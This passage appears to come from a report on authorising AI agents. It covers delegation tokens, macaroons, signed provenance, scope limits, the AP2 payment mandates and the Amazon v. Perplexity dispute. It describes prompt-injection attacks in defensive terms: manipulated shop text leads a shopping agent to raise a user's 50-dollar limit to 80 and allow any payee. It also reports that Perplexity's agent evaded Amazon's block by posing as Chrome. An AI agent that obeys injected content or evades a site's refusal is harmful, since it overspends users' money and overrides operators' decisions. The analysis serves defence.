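An outsider has to trust the authorisation server's record of the delegation chain, because the server writes it and neither agent signs its own part. The server also decides whether to include an `act` entry. Under the standard, a service bases its decision on the user and the current actor, and treats earlier actors as information only. A hotel that distrusted the travel agent would therefore have no standard way to take that into account.

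The standard allows a new token to have narrower scopes than the old one, but it does not require authority to shrink along the chain. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that recording a chain of delegation is different from narrowing the authority at each step.

Withdrawing a permission is also harder once there are several tokens. Jones describes an exchange as a one-time event that creates no close link between the old and new tokens. Suppose the hotel agent receives a one-hour token at 9:58 and Ines withdraws her permission at 10:00. The hotel agent can still book until 10:58, unless the server has a way to pass the withdrawal on, which the standard leaves to each implementation. The simplest remedy is to give tokens a short lifetime. In the standard's example, the new token lasts one minute.

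Cancelling everything downstream could also cut off a colleague of Ines's who uses the same hotel agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the VERA system, which instead removes individual links from a map of delegations. A shared agent keeps its access as long as one independent chain of permission still leads to it.

### Macaroons: limits that a holder can add but not remove

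With token exchange, an agent has to contact the authorisation server to get a narrower token. A macaroon, a type of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, lets the holder narrow it without contacting anyone. It uses HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a text and returns a short string. Nobody can produce the right string without the key, or work out the key from the string.

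Suppose the hotel site has a secret key *K* and issues a macaroon with the identifier *id*. It computes

s₀ = HMAC(*K*, *id*)

and gives the travel agent *id* and s₀. Anyone who holds the macaroon can add a constraint by using the latest string as the key for the next one:

sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, constraint *i*)

The travel agent adds "Lisbon only" and computes s₁, then adds "up to 200 euros" and computes s₂. It passes on *id*, the two constraints and s₂, but keeps s₀ and s₁ to itself. To check the macaroon, the site starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and compares its result with s₂. It then checks that the booking satisfies every constraint.

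The hotel agent might try to remove the price limit by deleting it from the text. The site would then calculate s₁, which does not match the s₂ that the agent presents. The agent would need to present s₁ instead, but working that out from s₂ means reversing HMAC. Adding "up to 5,000 euros" gains it nothing, because the site still applies the 200-euro limit. But the travel agent still has s₀ and could book without either limit, so a macaroon narrows only what the next holder receives.

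Macaroons are less useful in a dispute. The site checks them with the same key *K* that it uses to create them, so it could also have forged any macaroon it produces in court. If Ines's firm denies permitting a booking, a judge who repeats the calculation learns only that the macaroon came from someone who had *K* or a string derived from it, which includes the site. A public-key signature avoids this problem because the site can verify it without being able to create it. A macaroon also does not identify who added each constraint. Neither weakness matters much to a site that only wants to protect itself against overreaching agents.

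### What gets lost in "book something reasonable"

These tokens all depend on limits that a program can check, but Ines is more likely to ask the agent to "book something reasonable". South and colleagues suggest that a language model translate such an instruction into structured rules, which the user then reviews and corrects. They recommend basing the rules on resources, such as websites, files and accounts, because these can be listed, while tasks are harder to define in advance.

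For Ines's flight, the model might produce rules requiring an economy ticket with at most one stop, arrival before nine on the day of the meeting and a price of up to 400 euros. A program can check these rules, but whether a ticket is "reasonable" depends on the alternatives. A 390-euro ticket satisfies the rules even when a similar flight costs 150. During a trade fair, when every seat costs at least 450 euros, the rules block a purchase that Ines would readily approve. The rules also omit problems nobody thought of, such as an eleven-hour wait in Frankfurt or a non-refundable ticket to see a client who often cancels.

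The agent can still try to follow the original sentence when choosing a flight within the limits, which contain the damage if it chooses poorly. South and colleagues recommend this division, and they do not consider plain language reliable enough to enforce a permission by itself.

User review is a weak check on the translation. Ines can spot a price limit of 4,000 euros where she expected 400, but a missing rule is much harder to notice. Rules can also become outdated. In an example from South and colleagues, a user gives an agent access to a project's folders but not to the financial ones, and the model writes a rule that blocks a folder called "financials2023". The agent might still be able to open the following year's folder, depending on how the rest of the rule is written.

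An attacker may also target the translation, using prompt injection to make the model write broader permissions than the user wanted. The model should therefore set the limits before it reads any outside material, much as CaMeL's planning model writes its program without seeing untrusted text. Zhou and Zhang similarly point out that when a model chooses a token's scope, cryptography can stop later agents from widening that scope but can't correct one that was too wide to begin with.

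### Signing each step of the chain

A token could contain both the user's original sentence and the limits the software enforced, so that an investigator can compare the two. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) describes a design called Human Delegation Provenance, whose token can hold both. The token contains the user's intent in plain language and structured fields, such as the sensitivity of the data and, optionally, a list of permitted tools. The issuer signs these at the start. Each agent that takes over part of the work then adds a signed entry, or hop, stating what it did. Each hop's signature covers the original signature and all earlier hops, so changing an old entry invalidates every signature from that point on.

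A recipient verifies a token by checking its version, expiry time, original signature, hop numbering, the signature on each hop, the maximum number of hops, and the session. The recipient needs only the issuer's public key, the session's identifier and the time, so it can do this offline.

Dalugoda, who works for the security company Helixar, has published software for the protocol and argues for its security from the strength of the signature method. That argument leaves several problems open:

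- In version 0.1, every signature uses the issuer's key. If the agents hold that key, any of them can forge a hop in another's name. If the issuer signs for them, the chain is the issuer's own account of events. Separate keys for agents are planned for the next version.
- Someone could delete the last hop. The remaining hops would still be in order and their signatures would still be valid, so the seven checks would accept the shorter chain.
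- There is no list of withdrawn permissions. Ines would have to wait for the token to expire, by default after 24 hours, although an issuer can choose a lifetime of a few minutes.
- The protocol records the limits but leaves their enforcement to other software. An agent can also describe its own action misleadingly, and the signature will be valid all the same.

### Making authority shrink at each step

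*Bounded Agents* deals with enforcement. Muruaga's system runs outside the model and checks each action against a scope with four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D), and forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the system combines the first agent's scope with the scope for the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

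The second agent gets only the permissions that both scopes contain, and every prohibition that either contains. If the hotel agent's role mistakenly includes the payroll system, the hotel agent still can't access payroll, because the travel agent had no access to it. The forbidden combinations restrict actions that are allowed separately but risky together, which most tokens don't do. For example, an agent may be allowed to read client contracts and to send e-mail to outsiders, but doing both in one session could leak a contract. The system keeps a record of earlier actions and blocks the second action in such a pair.

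Muruaga tested the system on 3,154 cases, including attacks from the public benchmarks AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ASB. In one test, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command straight after the agent's first legitimate one, as if the model had already been deceived, so the result did not depend on whether the model would resist the attack. On AgentDojo, the success rate for data theft fell from between 75 and 100 per cent to zero. A further check, which compares each action with the declared task, reduced destructive actions from 38.6 to 4 per cent and manipulation from 90.5 to 12.1 per cent. The system also lowered agents' scores on ordinary work by 8.6 percentage points in one setting and 13.9 in another.

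The remaining manipulation is unsurprising because the system checks what kind of action an agent takes and on what resource, but not the details of every command. For example, it could allow a permitted type of payment to the wrong recipient. Muruaga's proof that forbidden combinations cannot occur assumes that someone has listed them all and that the system handles requests one at a time. The tests come from the system's own designer, though the code and data are public.

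### Whether the person had the authority to give

Ines's signature, like the clinic receptionist's, may be valid even though she has no right to spend the firm's money. She may have moved to another department last month, or her limit may have changed. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026) proposes checking her authority at the moment of payment against the firm's current record of who may approve what, for which purpose and up to what amount. The check applies to people as well as agents, since a finance director can also rely on an authority that the company has since changed.

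The system also enforces a limit on total spending, which a token cannot do by itself. Suppose Ines has 500 euros for the whole trip. The travel agent wants a 390-euro flight and the hotel agent wants a 300-euro room. If they check the budget at the same moment, both see 500 euros and go ahead, spending 690. Blackburn and colleagues' system prevents this by reserving the money before it approves a payment. Once it reserves 390 euros for the flight, only 110 are left, so it refuses the hotel agent's request. When it approves a payment, it issues a credential that is valid for one exact transaction and can be used only once.

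A macaroon or an HDP token that a site verifies offline cannot replace this, because two sites can each accept a copy of the same token without any record of the other's sales. Total limits and prompt revocation both require a shared, up-to-date record and a connection to whoever keeps it.

*Provable Authority* is a white paper by executives of ChainIT, which sells the system, and it illustrates the design with a scenario instead of a test. The check relies on the firm's record, so if nobody has entered Ines's transfer, the system will confirm an authority she no longer has. Payment systems also have to require the credential, or an agent with another way to pay can avoid the procedure.

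*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) similarly proposes evaluating delegation at the time of use. It treats a delegation as a contract with conditions, for example that an agent may read an employee's mailbox only from inside the company's network. The firm's software consults a map of these delegations and conditions for each request, in addition to its existing access rules. Ibrahim and Li, who work at Huawei, offer formal proofs and measured how much processing time the checks add on large synthetic models of an organisation. Those measurements do not show how well the checks would withstand an attack.

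### Proving that a request met a policy without revealing the details

A booking site may need to know that a trip complies with the firm's travel policy, but the firm may not want to reveal Ines's grade or the reason for her visit. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party show that a statement is true without disclosing the information behind it. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández, 2026) applies such proofs to a single request by an agent.

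The site would see an identifier for the agent, hashes of the request and its circumstances, an identifier for the version of the policy, a number that prevents reuse, and a time. The agent's secret key, the request itself and Ines's details would stay private. The proof would then establish four things together:

- the agent knows the secret key behind its identifier;
- the private request matches the public hash;
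- the private circumstances match their public hash;
- the request, the circumstances and Ines's details satisfy the policy.

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández built a proof of concept with Groth16, an established method. It implements only part of the model and leaves out the link to the circumstances, so it shows that such a proof is feasible but not that the full scheme works. The model itself covers only one agent and one checkpoint, without sub-agents.

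None of the four conditions requires the firm to have certified private details such as Ines's grade. Unless the policy requires the firm's signature, an agent could invent a grade that satisfies the policy and produce a valid proof. A proof about a request also does not establish what happened next. A site that received a valid proof for a 390-euro flight could still charge for a different one. The two researchers distinguish evidence of identity, authorisation and execution, and regard linking them as an open problem.

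### Standards that are still in draft

Token exchange has been an approved internet standard since January 2020, but Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that it has no common rules for preserving and validating a chain of actors across several exchanges. They propose six variants, which differ in how much of the chain a service can see and whether it can verify the chain cryptographically. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, addresses the lack of a consistent way to represent an agent acting for a user across different types of token.

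Both documents are Internet-Drafts, as is HDP. Anyone can submit one to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops the internet's technical standards, and a draft lapses after about six months unless its authors renew it. McGuinness's version was due to expire on 1 November 2026, and the version from Prasad and colleagues expires on 17 December. In the United States, NIST published a concept paper on agent identity, which sets no requirements, in February 2026 and later summarised the responses.

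According to Zhou and Zhang, MCP's authorisation rules and A2A, which developers already use, standardise broad scopes and how the two ends of a connection identify themselves, but do not tie a permission to a particular operation. Dalugoda reports that the OpenID Foundation, which maintains OpenID Connect, has acknowledged that current protocols do not work well for agents that create sub-agents or represent several people at once. Dalugoda also cites a 2025 survey of 30 deployed agent systems in which only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests cryptographically.

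### What a token would change in a dispute

Without such tokens, a court has to judge whether an agent appeared to have permission. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a person or company can be responsible for an agent's act if an outsider could reasonably believe that the agent had permission, even if it did not. The doctrine developed for human agents, and South and colleagues think it is unclear how courts will apply it to AI. They cite a case in which Air Canada denied liability for information from its chatbot and lost, because the chatbot was part of the airline's own digital infrastructure.

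A delegation token would give both sides better evidence of what the agent was authorised to do. If the booking site sold Ines's agent a business-class seat after receiving a token with a 400-euro limit, the site could hardly claim that it reasonably believed the purchase was authorised. If the token contained no price limit, the site would have a much better case, and the firm would have to explain why it let employees sign permissions without one.

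## Agent Payments Protocol: signed permission for a purchase

Ines gave her travel agent a token that a booking site can check to see what the agent may do. Paying for the ticket also involves her bank, a card network and the company that handles the site's payments. Their systems are built on the assumption that a person is pressing "buy" on a website. When an agent places the order, the bank receives a valid card number and an amount, but it can't tell from these whether the cardholder chose the item, left the choice to software or knows nothing about the purchase.

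Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 to fill this gap. It adds signed permissions, called mandates, that shops and payment companies can check. The mandates help most with whether the user authorised a particular purchase, which is the first of three open questions about purchases by agents listed in AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*. The other two are whether the agent's request reflects what the user wanted and who is accountable if something goes wrong.

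### From three mandates to two

AP2's older overview describes the three kinds of mandate in version 0.1. An Intent Mandate set the conditions for buying while the user was away, and a Cart Mandate recorded the user's approval of a particular cart. A Payment Mandate showed the card network and the user's bank that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Version 0.2 followed in April 2026 and was still current in the August documentation. It divides the mandates by recipient. The Checkout Mandate covers the goods and goes to the shop, while the Payment Mandate covers the money and goes to the payment companies. Each can be either open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which approves one final cart.

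Google has since donated AP2 to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind passkeys, where two working groups will continue the specification. Mastercard has contributed Verifiable Intent, a related design it developed with Google. Nishant Kaushik, FIDO's chief technology officer, says AP2 coordinates permission between companies, while Verifiable Intent proves what the user permitted. Verifiable Intent links the user to a cryptographic key, often through their device, and records the limits they set. Banks, card networks and shops can then check the permission without relying on one company's private logs.

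The two designs overlap because AP2's mandates are already signed evidence with limits attached. Verifiable Intent can also work with other payment protocols. Kaushik says one purpose of the joint work is to stop protocols from describing consent and constraints in incompatible ways.

### Buying with the user present

AP2 defines three other roles besides the shopping agent and the shop. The credential provider, for example a digital wallet, holds the user's card details and issues payment tokens that stand in for them. The payment processor handles the shop's side of the payment. The trusted surface is the screen where the user reviews and approves a mandate, and no language model may control it. AP2 is designed on the assumption that prompt injection cannot be prevented, so it treats every agent as a potential attacker and requires conventional code for all verification.

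Suppose Marta is at her phone while her agent buys running shoes:

1. The agent fills a cart, and the shop signs the final version, with its items and total. AP2 calls this signed cart the checkout.
2. The agent drafts a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate. Both contain the hash of the checkout.
3. The trusted surface shows Marta the contents. She approves with her fingerprint, and it signs both mandates with her private key.
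4. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and issues a payment token.
5. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop checks that the hash matches the current cart, then starts the payment.
6. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

Because both mandates contain the same hash, a thief can't use Marta's Payment Mandate to pay for a different cart. The hash also protects her privacy, because the credential provider and the card network see it instead of the items in her cart. They still see the payee, the amount and the card. To prevent them from guessing the contents by hashing likely carts, AP2 requires some randomness in the shop's signature, which is part of the hashed text.

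The signature on the mandates may not be Marta's own. AP2 allows two arrangements:

- **User credential.** An outside issuer that the shop and payment companies trust gives Marta a digital credential, and she signs with its key. She can use it with many different agents.
- **Trusted agent provider.** The company that supplies the agent shows Marta the mandate and signs with its own key after she approves. Every shop and payment company has to decide whether to trust that company.

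As with South and colleagues' delegation tokens, the supplier's signature is weaker evidence than Marta's own if she later denies giving her approval.

AP2's documentation acknowledges that an ordinary online checkout could often replace this procedure, because Marta sees and approves the final cart herself. The mandates are more useful when she is away.

### Buying after the user has left

If Marta wants the agent to wait for a lower price, she signs two open mandates that contain her conditions and the agent's public key, then leaves the purchase to the agent. When the agent finds suitable shoes, it signs two closed mandates with its own private key. Each closed mandate contains a hash that ties it to the corresponding open mandate.

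| | Marta present | Marta absent |
|---|---|---|
| Marta, or the agent's supplier, signs | Closed mandates for one cart | Open mandates with conditions |
| The agent signs | Nothing | Closed mandates for one cart |
| The shop checks | The signature and the cart | Both signatures, the cart, and her conditions on shops and items |
| The credential provider checks | The signature on the Payment Mandate | Both signatures, and her conditions on amount, payee and date |
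| The payment processor checks | That the token belongs to this cart | The same, and the link to her open Checkout Mandate |

The shop and the credential provider are therefore the enforcement points. Marta's spending limit is in the Payment Mandate, which doesn't normally go to the shop. This protects her, because a shop that knew she would pay 120 dollars would have less reason to offer the shoes for 105. The protection is weaker if the shop processes its own payments, which AP2 permits, or if the agent reveals the limit while asking about prices. The open mandates can also hide individual conditions behind hashes, so the agent discloses only those a company needs. For example, the first shop on Marta's list need not learn the name of the second.

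The agent's private key needs protection too. If the language model can use it freely, an attacker who takes control of the model can sign for any purchase that meets Marta's conditions. AP2 suggests putting the key behind conventional code that checks each closed mandate before signing it.

### Shoes for up to 120 dollars

Suppose Marta asks for one pair of a particular running shoe, in red or blue, for up to 120 dollars, from either of two shops, before Friday. Simplified, her open mandates might read:

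```
Open Checkout Mandate
  line_items:         1 of [shoe-red-39, shoe-blue-39]
  allowed_merchants:  [Shop A, Shop B]

Open Payment Mandate
  amount_range:       max 12000, currency USD
  allowed_payees:     [Shop A, Shop B]
  reference:          hash of the open Checkout Mandate

Both
  cnf:                the agent's public key
  exp:                Thursday, 23:59:59
```

The agent finds the red pair at Shop A for 118 dollars, plus 9 for delivery. The shop and the item satisfy the Checkout Mandate. The credential provider then compares the transaction total of 127 dollars with Marta's maximum and refuses.

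Whether this is the right result depends on what she meant:

| What Marta meant | Maximum in the mandate | Result at 118 + 9 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| 120 dollars including delivery | 120 | Refused, as she wanted |
| 120 dollars for the shoes, with delivery extra | 120 | Refused, although she would have agreed |
| 120 dollars for the shoes, with delivery extra | 130 | Accepted, but so are shoes at 130 with free delivery |

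Version 0.2 doesn't define a condition that limits the price of an item. Developers can add new kinds of condition, but a company that doesn't recognise one must treat it as unmet. It can then return an error that brings Marta back to approve the cart herself. Another problem is that the shop, which wants to make the sale, would have to check the item price, because the credential provider sees only the total.

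Even the 120-dollar total can be misread. AP2's documentation defines the maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example for that field shows 100.50. A developer who followed the example might write 120, which a company following the definition would read as 1.20 dollars. This mistake would only block purchases. The opposite mistake, reading 12000 as dollars, would raise Marta's limit a hundredfold.

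The deadline "before Friday" must become an exact time, because Thursday ends at different times in Chicago and Berlin. Marta may also have meant that the shoes should arrive before Friday, but the standard conditions for a Checkout Mandate cover only the shops and the items, so her mandate doesn't require delivery by then.

### Checking for expiry and earlier use

Expiry is simple to enforce. On Friday morning the shop or the credential provider compares the current time with the `exp` field and rejects the mandate. AP2 recommends the shortest lifetime that still lets the agent finish the job.

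It is harder to check whether the mandate has already been used, because the mandate does not record this. Suppose the agent finds the shoes at both shops, for a total of 110 dollars at each, and signs a closed mandate for each purchase. Both purchases meet every condition and neither shop knows about the other sale, so Marta would get two pairs and pay 220 dollars.

AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* forbids an agent to present an open mandate again until it has received a signed rejection of the previous attempt, but a manipulated agent may break that rule. The credential provider, the card network and the payment processor are in a better position to stop a second payment, yet the documentation says only that they *may* reject overlapping mandates. AP2 therefore relies here on policy mode for the agent.

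If Marta does want repeated purchases, she can allow a monthly order and set a total budget. The credential provider then has to add up the earlier payments and approve a new one only if

new amount + sum of earlier amounts ≤ budget.

As with the shared budget for Ines's trip, this requires an up-to-date record of earlier payments.

In *Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) tested such a record before version 0.2 appeared. They built a verifier and sent it simulated requests from shopping agents. Some requests reused a valid mandate for the same task, and others redirected it to a different task or merchant. The full verifier stopped all of these attacks, with no false alarms in a run of 5,000, while a basic version that checked only the signature and expiry stopped none.

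The full version also kept a list of one-time numbers from used mandates and compared a hash of the task, agent, merchant and scope with the hash in the mandate. The list alone stopped repeats within a task but missed redirected mandates, while the hash check alone stopped redirected mandates but missed repeats within a task.

The basic verifier lacked the checks needed against these attacks, so the contrast between 0 and 100 per cent is less impressive than it looks. The processing time is more informative. Checking a mandate took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 simulated transactions a second, with most of that time spent verifying the signature.

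Lan and colleagues also report that the list needed only about 12 megabytes, and conclude that its size depends on peak activity rather than the total number of transactions. But that test lasted ten seconds, so the list could never hold more than ten seconds of requests. Their design normally keeps a number for 60 seconds, which is enough for a closed mandate that expires within a minute. Marta's open mandate is valid until Thursday night, so someone has to keep a record of its use until then.

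### Manipulating the agent before anyone signs

A record of used mandates doesn't help if an attacker changes what the agent asks for. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) tested a shopping agent built on AP2 version 0.1. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026), a later review of the protocol's security, reports that malicious text could alter the agent's ranking of products and make it leak the user's data, although the mandates were signed. If Marta approves the shoes at the top of a manipulated list, her signature is valid even though an attacker influenced her choice.

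AP2's designers accept that an agent may choose badly, and argue that the signed conditions limit the damage. This is true if nobody has tampered with the limit, but Aviv and colleagues show that an attacker may be able to raise it before the user signs. They found no complete public deployment of AP2, so they built their own and staged attacks on it.

In one scenario, a user wants a camera for no more than 50 dollars. The shopping agent consists of several smaller agents, one of which checks each draft mandate against the user's request. An update has loosened that agent's instructions, so it accepts deviations that the context seems to justify. The shop claims in its product terms that the purchase may need a higher limit. The shopping agent drafts a mandate for up to 80 dollars, payable to anyone, and the checking agent accepts it. The trusted surface presents the 80-dollar limit as a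 margin for the checkout, and the user approves it. The shop then charges 80 dollars for the camera.

No one has forged anything here, and the credential provider is right to accept the payment. An investigator who later saw only the mandates would conclude that the user had agreed to pay up to 80 dollars. The mandates don't include the user's conversation with the agent, which contains the original request for a 50-dollar camera.

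Aviv and colleagues' main remedy is to keep shop text out of the decision about limits. A shop may report a price or a fee, but that should never justify a higher maximum. Fixed rules outside the model should decide when to alert the user, and the trusted surface should reject any maximum above the figure the user gave. This resembles CaMeL, which tracks where each value came from. To make that check, the trusted surface needs a reliable copy of the user's original figure, which it can't get from an agent that may have been deceived.

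The camera is one of five demonstrations. In all, Aviv and colleagues list 48 threats and rate eight of them as high-risk in at least one type of system. The score averages a conventional measure of a software flaw's severity with a measure of how much the agent adds to the danger, then multiplies the result by 0.97 because the attacks are demonstrations rather than incidents. For manipulation of the agent before signing, this gives

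(8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 ≈ 7.2 out of 10.

Reusing a mandate scores 6.3 with a single agent and 6.7 with several, both medium risk. The researchers based the scores on their own judgement and assumed that a company had added no safeguards of its own. The scores don't estimate how often attacks would happen, but their order is plausible because a bank could notice the two similar payments from a reused mandate, whereas the camera purchase leaves one valid payment.

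Some of the other threats affect who can be held to account. On a marketplace, the mandate may name only the marketplace, not the seller who set the price or failed to send the goods. Privacy rules may require a company to delete records that are needed in a later dispute. One company can also play several or all of AP2's roles. If the agent's supplier also runs the trusted surface and the wallet, most of the evidence about Marta's approval comes from that supplier.

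### What a signature shows about consent

The signature establishes only what the trusted surface signed. Whether Marta saw the same terms depends on how accurately the screen displayed them, and Aviv and colleagues list mismatches between the displayed and the signed terms among their threats. AP2's specification therefore overstates what the records prove when it says that, once they pass verification, they can serve as evidence of what the user and each company "saw".

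Even if the display was accurate, she may not have read it. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of Claude Code, its programming agent, approve 93 per cent of permission prompts. NIST has raised a related concern about consent exhaustion, where people receive so many requests that they stop considering each one.

The 93 per cent approval rate is consistent with inattention but doesn't prove it, because most of those requests may deserve approval. If one request in a hundred were harmful, catching every harmful request would lower a user's approval rate by only one percentage point. A better study would include some requests that users ought to refuse and count how many they refuse. People may also take more care over a payment than over a command to run a software test, particularly if they see few payment requests.

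Open mandates reduce the number of approvals, but each approval covers more. Marta approves once, and the agent may then search for days without asking her about every cart. If she overlooks a mistake in that mandate, she gets no second chance to notice it before the agent pays. Shops can add requests of their own, because AP2 lets a shop that is unsure about an order bring the user back to confirm it.

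The wording of the request matters too, as it did for CaMeL's approval questions, and here the shopping agent drafts the mandate that Marta reviews. Aviv and colleagues recommend showing the exact maximum and stating clearly when a mandate allows payment to anyone. Marta might still not read the screen, but a card network could at least establish that the relevant fact was on it.

### When a purchase goes wrong

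AP2 sets out how to verify the records in a dispute. An investigator checks the signatures and conditions, recalculates the hash of the cart, and confirms that each receipt belongs to its mandate. The specification leaves the rest to others, including how long companies must keep the records and how a dispute proceeds. A card network would hold the Payment Mandate but would normally have to ask the shop or the agent for the Checkout Mandate. Version 0.2 has no automated way to request it.

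The records would help to different degrees in four common disputes:

| Dispute | What the records can show | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Marta approved the wrong shoes | The signed approval names that item | Whether the description misled her, and whether she can return them |
| The agent bought shoes she hadn't approved | Whether the cart met her signed conditions, and if not, which company should have refused | Whether the conditions matched her request |
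| Someone took over her account | Which key signed | Who was using it |
| The shoes never arrived | What the shop agreed to supply, and at what price | Whether anyone delivered them |

In the second case, if the shop sent boots that were not on Marta's list, the records suggest the shop is at fault, because it was required to compare the cart with her Checkout Mandate. If the mandate did list the boots because the agent misunderstood her, both companies did their jobs. The dispute is then between Marta and the agent's supplier, and AP2 has no rule for settling it.

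The account thief is harder to guard against under the trusted agent provider arrangement. Someone who logs in to Marta's account with the supplier may be able to approve a purchase there, and the supplier's signature will still be valid. A key locked in her own phone gives better protection, unless the thief also has the phone and can unlock it.

Legislation and contracts among banks, card networks and shops determine who is liable for a disputed payment. Those contracts cover chargebacks, in which the customer's bank reverses a card payment and the shop can contest the reversal. AP2's stated aim is to supply evidence that helps payment networks establish principles of liability, and the examples in its documentation are not binding.

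In the United States, federal law limits a credit-card holder's liability for unauthorised use to 50 dollars. A charge counts as unauthorised only if the person who made it had no actual, implied or apparent authority and the cardholder received no benefit. Marta's open mandate would be strong evidence that she gave actual authority for any purchase within its conditions, so it could count against her. A debit-card payment does not count as unauthorised if the customer gave the person who made it the means of access, unless the customer had already told the bank that this person was no longer authorised. These rules were written for people, and how they apply to a software agent is unsettled.

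In the European Union, the bank must generally refund an unauthorised payment. Its record that someone used the card or app doesn't necessarily prove that the customer agreed, and a court could take the same view of a valid mandate. The customer can also ask for a refund of a payment they did authorise if it went through the shop, the authorisation didn't state the exact amount, and the charge was more than they could reasonably have expected. An open mandate with a maximum of 120 dollars doesn't state the exact amount. The closed mandate does, but the agent signed it, so the bank and the customer could each use AP2's records to support their case.

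The mandates matter least in disputes over non-delivery. In the United States, non-delivery of a credit card purchase counts as a billing error, and card networks have chargeback rules for it. The Checkout Receipt shows that the shop accepted the order and gives an order number, but the shop still needs the courier's proof of delivery. AP2 also has a sample for x402, a protocol for paying in digital currency, where there is usually no card issuer to reverse the transfer. If Marta paid this way, she would have the same signed evidence but far fewer ways to recover her money.

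### How far AP2 is in use

AP2 is still mainly a specification with sample software. Its documentation demonstrates card and digital-currency purchases with mock companies in place of real payment services. It describes AP2 as becoming critical "in the near future", when users delegate whole purchases to agents. Aviv and colleagues also found no complete public deployment in August 2026, although companies may be running private trials.

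Some of the surrounding infrastructure is further along. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for shopping through AI services, has an extension for AP2. UCP specifies where the two mandates go in an order, and its version of 25 August 2026 explains how a business declares in its UCP profile that it accepts them. According to AP2's documentation, people can already use UCP to buy directly from shops through Google's AI Mode and Gemini, and AP2 is an optional addition for purchases made in the user's absence. A sale through these services therefore does not show that anyone signed or checked a mandate.

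Shops can also use other tools, such as Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, which helps a shop recognise an agent that visits its website. AP2 lets each shop choose which agents to trust. Marta's mandate can prove that she allowed her agent to buy from Shop A, but Shop A can still refuse the agent.

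## Amazon v. Perplexity: when the user permits and the website forbids

Amazon and Perplexity have been in court since November 2025 over whether an online shop may refuse access to a customer's AI agent. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet. Its optional agent, the Assistant, can log in to a customer's Amazon account, compare products and place orders. Users want the Assistant to do this, but Amazon has told Perplexity to keep it off Amazon's site.

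### From a quiet agreement to a lawsuit

Most of the early history comes from Amazon's side. *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), a letter from a lawyer for Amazon to Perplexity's chief executive, traces the dispute to November 2024, when Perplexity had a feature called Buy with Pro that placed customers' orders through a few Amazon accounts it managed. Customers risked trouble with returns because the orders weren't in their own accounts. According to Kaba, Perplexity agreed to stop and to keep agents out of the store until the two companies had settled on terms.

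In August 2025 Amazon noticed the Assistant operating in customers' accounts through a browser that identified itself as Google Chrome. Amazon asked Perplexity to identify the agent, Perplexity refused, and Amazon put up a technical block. Kaba writes that Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed the block within 24 hours. Amazon gave Perplexity until 3 November to comply with its letter, and sued the next day. In its complaint, quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon argues that trespass using "code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful.

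Amazon's Conditions of Use, which every customer accepts, have a section on agents. PPC Land's *Amazon forces shoppers into arbitration five years after dropping it* quotes the definition, which covers any software or service that takes "autonomous or semi-autonomous action" for somebody. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes to terms of service, reproduces the main rules. An agent must add "Agent/" and its name to the user agent string, the line of text that identifies a browser to a website. It must not conceal what it is doing, and it must stay out if Amazon has asked it to. The naming rule helps Amazon enforce a ban, so the maker of an unwelcome agent has an obvious reason to ignore the rule.

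### Two permissions for one purchase

Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and on a similar Californian statute. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), Amazon had to show under the federal Act that Perplexity intentionally accessed Amazon's servers without authorisation, or beyond its authorisation, and obtained information, causing at least $5,000 in damage.

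On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney, of the federal trial court in San Francisco, found that Amazon would probably succeed, although she thought it a close question. She granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while the case continues, barring the Assistant's use in customers' password-protected accounts. She found strong evidence that Comet enters these accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon" (quoted in Courthouse News).

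She relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Power Ventures ran a website that collected its users' data from social networks, with their consent. Facebook blocked the company and sent it a letter telling it to stop, but it carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that the users' consent was not enough once Facebook had refused. It compared the company to a person who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and arrives at the bank with a shotgun. The bank can throw that person out even though the friend gave permission to open the box.

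On this reasoning, a signed mandate would not have helped Perplexity, because nobody disputed that Comet's users had given permission. A mandate or delegation token can prove that users delegated control of their own money and, within Amazon's terms, their own accounts. But users have no authority over Amazon's servers to delegate. A bank that joins a payment protocol agrees in advance to act on a valid signature from its customer, but Amazon has made no such agreement about Comet.

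### Who "accesses" a website

The injunction never took effect, because the Ninth Circuit suspended it during the appeal. On 4 August the appeals court set it aside. Wilson Sonsini's summary shows how closely the judges followed the route of each message:

1. The browser on the user's own computer requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
2. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, along with the user's instructions.
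3. Perplexity's servers reply with an operation to perform on the page.
4. The Assistant performs it in the browser, and the browser again does the talking to Amazon.

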